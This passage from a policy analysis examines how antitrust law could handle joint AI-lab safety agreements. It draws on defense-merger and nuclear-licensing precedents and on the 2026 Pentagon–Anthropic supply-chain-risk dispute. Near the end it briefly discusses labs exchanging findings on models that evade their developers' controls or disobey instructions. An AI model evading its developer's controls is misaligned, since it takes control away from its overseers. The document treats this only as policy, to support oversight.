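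The Pentagon adopted this procedure in 1996 because of a confusing merger case. In 1992 the FTC sued to stop a merger between the two suppliers of tank ammunition. Parts of the Army favored the merger, but the Army's witness was allowed to say only that the Army had "no objection" and took no official position on the antitrust issues. The judge blocked the merger. Kovacic suspects that clear support from the Pentagon would have changed the result.

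The Pentagon's opinion of a defense merger now usually decides the outcome, because antitrust lawyers do not want to face its witnesses in court. In 2013 the FTC believed that the merger of rocket engine makers Aerojet and Rocketdyne would create a monopoly in certain control systems, but let it proceed because the Pentagon supported it. In 2001, by contrast, the Pentagon recommended against General Dynamics' purchase of Newport News Shipbuilding, which would have left one builder of nuclear ships.

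Judges have been harder to persuade than antitrust agencies. *National Security and Competition* (2024) lists three defense mergers that courts blocked between 1981 and 1992 despite security arguments. In one case, the judge accepted that the merger might be good for national defense but still blocked it. The Pentagon's influence therefore comes mostly from the agencies' freedom not to sue. That influence would be of limited use to AI labs, because private plaintiffs could still sue over a joint delay.

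In 2015, the Pentagon sought its own legal power to review mergers. The antitrust agencies replied in a joint statement that existing law was flexible enough, and the Pentagon withdrew its proposal.

### Antitrust advice on nuclear licenses

Section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 1970, once required the Atomic Energy Commission to get the Attorney General's antitrust advice before it licensed a commercial nuclear power plant. The Attorney General had up to 180 days to advise whether a license would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". The government published this advice, and the Attorney General could take part in any hearing. But the commission itself decided whether the license would have that effect. If it would, the commission could refuse the license, attach conditions, or grant it anyway if the region needed the power.

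At first, something close to a security agency judged competition, because the Atomic Energy Commission also made nuclear weapons. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no weapons work, took over the licensing. It could be firm, and ordered Alabama Power to offer a rural electric cooperative part ownership of the Farley nuclear plant. An appeals court upheld the order in 1982, about a decade after the review began.

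Congress ended the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's antitrust reviews for new applications in 2005, after the commission had argued that other agencies already did this work. The commission had learned to judge competition, but slowly, and it did not want to keep the job. A slow review did less damage to power plants, which take years to build, than it would do to a 120-day hold.

One feature of section 105 might suit AI better. In some cases the commission could issue a license before the antitrust review was finished, on condition that the company obey any later antitrust order.

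### Whether antitrust agencies can weigh catastrophic risk

The strength of the case against leaving everything to antitrust agencies depends on who benefits from an agreement. When the FTC made the ULA order final, Kovacic and two other commissioners argued that antitrust agencies need no special method for security claims, since they can ask the claimant to show an effect on price, quality or innovation (*Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, 2007). This worked for rockets because reliability is a form of quality, and the government both paid for the launches and relied on them.

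It works less well for the 120-day hold. AI subscribers would bear the cost, while everyone who depends on the power grid would benefit. Suppose the hold would cost customers $300 million and a successful attack on the grid would cost $30 billion. On those invented figures, the hold is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a successful attack by more than one percentage point. Antitrust economists could estimate the cost to customers, but their data on past prices and sales would not help them estimate the change in risk. They might also treat an unnecessary hold as being as serious a mistake as a failure to prevent an attack, although the hold ends after 120 days and a blackout may kill people.

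In *Professional Engineers*, a case about a ban on competitive bidding, the Supreme Court held that courts applying the rule of reason may consider only an agreement's effect on competition. An antitrust lawyer therefore could not defend the hold under the Sherman Act by arguing that it would save lives. The Pentagon's advisers accepted this limit in 1994 and recommended raising security arguments with prosecutors, who can choose not to sue.

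This limit is also close to the mainstream view of what antitrust law is for. The OECD treats security as relevant to a competition case when it affects competitive conditions, not as a separate objective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* says antitrust law is neither intended nor appropriate for dealing with national security, but warns that breaking up an AI lab could have security consequences. Gail Slater took a similarly firm position as head of the Antitrust Division, according to the headline of MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*.

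But *Professional Engineers* interprets a statute, and the Court said that arguments for exempting an industry belong in Congress. Congress can direct an official who understands catastrophic risk to consider it. The case is therefore a good reason to have someone outside the antitrust agencies judge the danger, but not to take the competition questions away from those agencies, which have the expertise to answer them.

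### Deciding, advising or sharing

| | Security agency decides alone | Security agency advises the Attorney General | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | Wartime power to halt antitrust cases, 1942–1945 | Defense merger review | Section 708 |
| Who can refuse an agreement | The security agency | The Attorney General | Either |
| Likely speed | Fastest | Depends on the Attorney General | Slowest |
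| Main risk | Agreements broader than the danger requires | Too little weight on a classified danger | Deadlock, or approval out of habit |

The wartime precedent is discouraging. From March 1942 the Secretaries of War and the Navy could stop an antitrust case they considered harmful to the war effort. A longtime Antitrust Division lawyer recalled about 25 postponed cases. Some involved conduct from before the war, and the secretaries also stopped an inquiry into the Hawaiian pineapple industry. Some of the delays were reasonable, since preparing for trial took executives away from munitions production, and the government suspended the time limit for bringing cases so that it could sue later. Still, the secretaries had little reason to refuse a supplier's request, because the harm fell on other customers and not on their departments.

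If the security agency only gave advice, competition experts would stay in charge, but the Attorney General would have to decide whether a model could really cause a regional blackout. The Attorney General might reject a justified hold. Or the Attorney General might simply follow the advice, as the FTC did with United Launch Alliance (ULA), and the security agency would then be making the decision without taking formal responsibility for it.

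Shared approval fits a joint delay better because each official would decide the part their staff understands. It could still fail in several ways.

The security agency and the Attorney General could deadlock. The ULA review took 17 months from the companies' announcement to the FTC's vote, but a dispute over an AI model might last only days before the release made it irrelevant. The president could choose between the two appointees, but would have little time to examine the evidence. Congress could borrow from section 105 and let the security agency provisionally approve an urgent hold for, say, 21 days without waiting for the Attorney General. The hold would end unless the Attorney General made the competition finding by then. The labs would not take part without full antitrust protection for the provisional period.

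The Attorney General has already deferred to a defense agency once under Section 708. In January 1956 the acting Attorney General announced that the Justice Department would withdraw its approval of the oil companies' voluntary agreement because its harm outweighed its contribution to defense. The Office of Defense Mobilization objected, and the acting Attorney General accepted a compromise that left the agreement in force. According to O'Keefe, the government and the companies also secretly agreed that new antitrust safeguards would apply only to gathering information and would have no effect in an emergency that required joint action.

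The Attorney General should find it easier to resist the Pentagon than the FTC did over ULA. The FTC would have had to win in court against the Pentagon's witnesses, while an Attorney General can stop a Section 708 agreement by declining to sign. But a signed two-sentence finding does not show whether anyone resisted. The FTC got the Pentagon to explain its support for ULA in a public letter, so we can compare the Pentagon's predictions with the results. Congress could require a public explanation from both officials, with secret details in an annex. The Attorney General would have to name the alternatives that would harm competition less and explain why each would fail.

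The Justice Department may have too few antitrust staff with security clearances. Many of its lawyers work with classified information, since it prosecutes spies and applies for surveillance warrants, but the number of its antitrust economists who could read an NSA finding on an AI model is not public. If only two or three could, the Attorney General would have little choice but to trust the sponsor's account of the danger.

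The department could reduce this problem by dividing the work. Economists without clearances could study the labs' customers, prices and release plans, which are commercially sensitive but usually unclassified. A small cleared team would ask the NSA's testers how long repairs to the grid would take and whether vetted customers could safely use the models. Some of the team would need to be economists, since a lawyer might not notice that a harmless change to the test would let a smaller developer keep selling. The team would need its clearances before the first urgent request, because a new Top Secret clearance can take longer to get than the hold lasts.

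## When the certifier is also a military customer

If the Attorney General's staff cannot check a classified danger themselves, they need a sponsor with little to gain from the outcome. The Department of War has much to gain, because it buys AI models from the same companies whose agreements it would certify. In 2026 it also tried to cut off one of those companies from the whole defense industry after the two disagreed about safety limits.

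### Three conflicts of interest

The department would certify limits on products it buys. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept sued to obtain. A customer cares about delivery dates and terms of use, and an AI safety agreement can change both. A lab that wants its contract renewed might accept a bad agreement, or give up a good one, to please the department.

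The department also wants the capabilities that an agreement might delay. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo set a goal of giving the military new models within 30 days of their public release. Because the 30 days start at public release, a 120-day hold on release would also delay the military's access, unless the agreement made an exception for it.

The other conflict is over the meaning of safety. Defense officials spend their careers on foreign adversaries, so they will readily see the danger in a model that China could steal or hackers could use. They have less reason to look for danger in a model that disobeys its developer or a chatbot that harms its users. An official could neglect these dangers in good faith, even with no contract at stake.

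Intelligence agencies use commercial models as well, so they have the same conflicts, though probably on a smaller scale.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic allowed the military some uses it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department knew about the limits when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

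In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Hegseth's January memo then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats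 were hard to reconcile, since together they treated Claude as both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to comply. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense.

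Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend the agreement, and Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3 under two different laws, which the company had to challenge in two different courts.

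| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the designation | April 8: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it | Claude's limits and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations |
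| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending in mid-November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave those reasons in a four-page memo he wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. But the company had no access to models once the military had installed them, and the government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

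The D.C. Circuit's majority gave the department much more deference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

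Replacing Claude took the military longer than planned. In March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. American forces were then using them in operations in Iran, and an official said it would take more than a month just to begin the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September the department was still moving classified work to other companies' models, some of them tuned for military use. It had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report that Prensa Libre reprinted as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

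On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, but the dissent makes a rehearing plausible.

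### Power over the applicants

Companies join a Section 708 agreement voluntarily, at least in law. Suppose the Department of War invited four labs to join the 120-day hold, and one of them insisted that the military wait along with everyone else. That lab would know that Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with exclusion and compulsion in the same meeting, and that Anthropic expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It might well drop its objection even if the department didn't repeat the threat.

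Lin's ruling protects a company that the government punishes for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit, however, described Anthropic's refusal itself as "the impetus" for the designation in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). If that reasoning survives, the department may be able to exclude a lab for refusing its terms whenever it can plausibly connect the refusal to a military risk.

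The dispute also suggests that requiring a written finding can be a weak check. Section 3252 required Hegseth to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, a requirement similar to the Attorney General's competition finding. He stated that conclusion, but the government's record identified no measure he had considered. A certifier who only has to assert that an agreement is necessary could also do so without identifying any alternatives. Section 708 at least requires a second official to sign.

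The dispute is much weaker evidence of how the department would treat an AI safety agreement, because nobody asked it to certify one. It was bargaining over a product for its own use, and even Lin accepted that it was free to choose another supplier. An official who resists limits on military use of a model can still support limits on what hackers can download. The dispute also involved only one president and one Secretary, and the appeals court considered their decision reasonable.

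The dispute also does not show that a civilian certifier would have been independent. Offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products in early March. The day after Trump's order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear weapons questions, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models. Much of the pressure came from the president, and a civilian agency would have faced it too.

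### A delay of cyber-capable models

The department would probably favor the 120-day hold if the military could use the models in the meantime. The government's behavior over Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyberattack capabilities, supports this prediction. The NSA was deploying Mythos in April, weeks after the designation, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A hold with a military exception would have little downside for the department and would give it four months with a tool that most others lacked. The department would therefore have some reason to approve the hold too readily and end it too late.

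The NSA has a more specific conflict, because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The flaws that operators would repair during the hold may also let the NSA into foreign networks that run the same software. The agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, and warned the company only after someone had stolen the tool it used to do so. Hackers then used that tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An NSA official advising on the hold might be slow to tell grid operators about some of the flaws the new models had found.

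A joint limit on training would probably get the opposite response. It would delay the military's future models along with everyone else's, and the department would argue that China would catch up. That argument might be correct, but it would also suit the department's interests as a customer.

### A shared ban on certain military uses

Suppose instead that the four labs agreed not to supply models for fully autonomous weapons until the models had passed a joint reliability test. They would have a good reason to act together, since a limit that only one lab imposes achieves little if a rival takes the contract within hours.

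The department would almost certainly refuse to certify an agreement among labs to limit military use of their models. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, although other companies were ready to replace it. If every leading lab imposed the same limit, the military would have no comparable replacement, and the accusation would be much closer to the truth.

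The department could refuse to certify the agreement without being biased. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had automatically broken the law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The labs would want safety rather than money, but they would also be using a joint refusal to impose terms on a government. A neutral certifier might tell them to ask Congress to restrict autonomous weapons instead. But because the department would be ruling on an application directed against itself, outsiders could not tell whether it had refused on principle or out of self-interest.

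The department might approve a version that covered only the joint test and left each lab free to decide what to sell. Commanders want to know when a weapon will fail, and Pentagon policy has required rigorous testing of autonomous weapons since 2012.

### An exchange of loss-of-control findings

The labs might also agree to tell each other when a model evades its developer's controls. The department would probably approve, because it would lose nothing and might learn of faults in models it uses.

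Neglect is the more likely problem, because the exchange might not involve a foreign adversary and the sponsor would have to work harder to connect it to national defense.

In his memo, for example, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and called Claude a "black box", but he attributed the danger to a "hostile" supplier. The government later conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other model of that kind. If all such models are unpredictable, replacing one supplier does little to address the problem, and sharing findings between labs would help more.

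Labs might also hold back safety findings, because a lab that admits its model disobeyed instructions gives a major customer a reason to call it unreliable. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill" professional debate about AI's risks. If a finding concerned a model already running on classified networks, the department would have a reason to classify the finding, and other labs that trained their models in a similar way might never learn of the fault.

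### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, was the best-known American agency with this kind of conflict. In 1954 Congress also told it to encourage private nuclear power and regulate the safety of nuclear plants.

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be confident that a new type of reactor could run safely near Detroit. The commission at first withheld their report and gave the builders a construction permit. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, partly because the commission would have to consider safety again before the plant could operate. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. In the early 1970s, researchers who worked for the commission testified that they doubted its rules for emergency cooling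 systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its weapons and research work to a new energy agency.

One argument for keeping the two roles together was that the experts were all in one place, and supporters of a security certifier make a similar argument today. But when Congress divided the commission, the regulatory staff took their expertise to the new agency.

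The weapons plants are a closer parallel than the power reactors because their conflict of interest continued after 1974. The energy agency and its successor, the Department of Energy, produced material for bombs and supervised the safety of their own plants. Plants such as Hanford in Washington State and Rocky Flats in Colorado contaminated their surroundings over decades, and secrecy made it harder for neighbors to find out. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine these plants, but the board can only make recommendations.

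The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission fails in one important respect, because a military certifier could be biased for or against a delay. The commission's conflict of interest gave it a reason to let plants run, so critics knew which bias to correct for. A military certifier might refuse a delay that slowed its own models and approve one that slowed only everyone else's. Outsiders would have to examine each agreement to see which decision would serve the department's interests.

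Separating the roles also did not fully solve the problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

### The military's own safety record

Defenders of a military certifier can reply that nobody has stronger reasons to want reliable machines than people whose lives depend on them. The military's record supports this. American nuclear weapons must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a significant nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives go off at a single point by accident. After bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on alert. The Air Force's rate of serious accidents fell from more than 40 per 100,000 flight hours in 1947 to fewer than two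 in most recent years. Part of that improvement came from better aircraft, but training and careful accident investigation also contributed.

The Navy's reactor program is the strongest evidence that one office can both promote a technology and regulate it well. The office designs the reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers and also oversees their safety, and it has gone seven decades without a reactor accident. Its director normally serves for eight years and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which makes it easier to resist pressure from commanders to move quickly.

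After an aircraft crash, the US military keeps the safety investigation separate from any legal one and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold such statements from a company that had requested them under FOIA. If a certifier made AI labs a similar promise about loss-of-control reports, it would probably receive more of them, provided the labs believed it.

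This is good evidence that the military can control dangers to its own forces, but weaker evidence that it can control dangers to other people, such as those the weapons plants posed to their neighbors. "Reliable" can also mean different things to a commander and to the public. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about a model that stops working during an operation. A model that refuses to attack a power grid is safer for the public, but a joint test that measured only obedience would count that refusal as a failure.

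### Separating certification from procurement

Michael negotiated Anthropic's contract and then wrote the memo that called the company a security risk. He is also building the government's system for incident warnings. Congress could bar anyone involved in buying AI from working on certification, and bar certifying staff from sharing a lab's confidential findings with the department's buyers.

Giving certification to an office separate from the officials who buy AI would prevent much everyday favoritism. It probably would not have changed the outcome in 2026, because Hegseth announced the designation before Michael wrote the memo. An office under the same Secretary would have faced the same pressure. Congress created an office in 1983 to test weapons independently of the officials who buy them, and Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. A certifier with a fixed term and a protected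 budget would be harder to weaken this way.

### Defining safety in the statute

Congress could list the dangers that an agreement may address, including accidents, loss of control and serious harm to users. The certifier could not then justify rejecting an exchange of loss-of-control findings on the grounds that no foreign adversary was involved. The Schiff-Banks bill already lists loss of control.

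Section 3252, one of the laws at issue in the Anthropic cases, concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers sabotage by "any person", and the majority accepted that it could apply to a supplier that was open about its restrictions. A careful definition can therefore stop an official from using a power too broadly, but only if judges are willing to enforce it. A definition also cannot make an agency look for dangers that do not interest it.

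A more specific rule should require the public text of an agreement to state whether the government may use a model that the labs are withholding from everyone else, and require the certifier to justify that military exception separately. In the 120-day example, the department might have good grounds to let military network defenders use the models. It would be harder to explain why a safety agreement should also let the military use them in attacks.

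### Banning retaliation

The First Amendment already prohibits the government from punishing a company for its speech, and it gave Anthropic some protection quickly: Judge Lin suspended one designation 17 days after the company sued. But the other designation stayed in force, and the military stopped using Claude. A startup that depended on one large government contract might not have survived long enough to win its case.

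A statute could go further by protecting a lab that declines to join an agreement, asks for different terms or reports a fault in its own model. If the department excluded that lab within, say, a year, it would have to prove that it would have done so anyway. In ordinary purchasing, though, the department can always say that it preferred another company's model, and sometimes that will be true. This protection would therefore work best against public blacklisting, and much less well when the department quietly gives a contract to another company.

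### Adding a civilian co-decider

The Attorney General makes a finding about competition but leaves the sponsor to judge the danger. A second civilian official with technical staff could help make that judgment. That official could ask whether the hold should end once the grid operators had finished their repairs, even if the department might prefer to extend it to keep its advantage.

The department should probably give evidence about a shared ban on military uses but leave the decision to others, since it would be the target of the agreement. Congress might reasonably keep such bans out of the certification system and vote on the restrictions itself.

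A civilian official who shared the decision with the department's official would be a check on the department but not on the president, who can dismiss either of them. Some of the agencies that dropped Claude in the days after Trump's order had no military role. Only a court or Congress could have stopped them, which is a strong reason to let a lab challenge a certifier's refusal in court.
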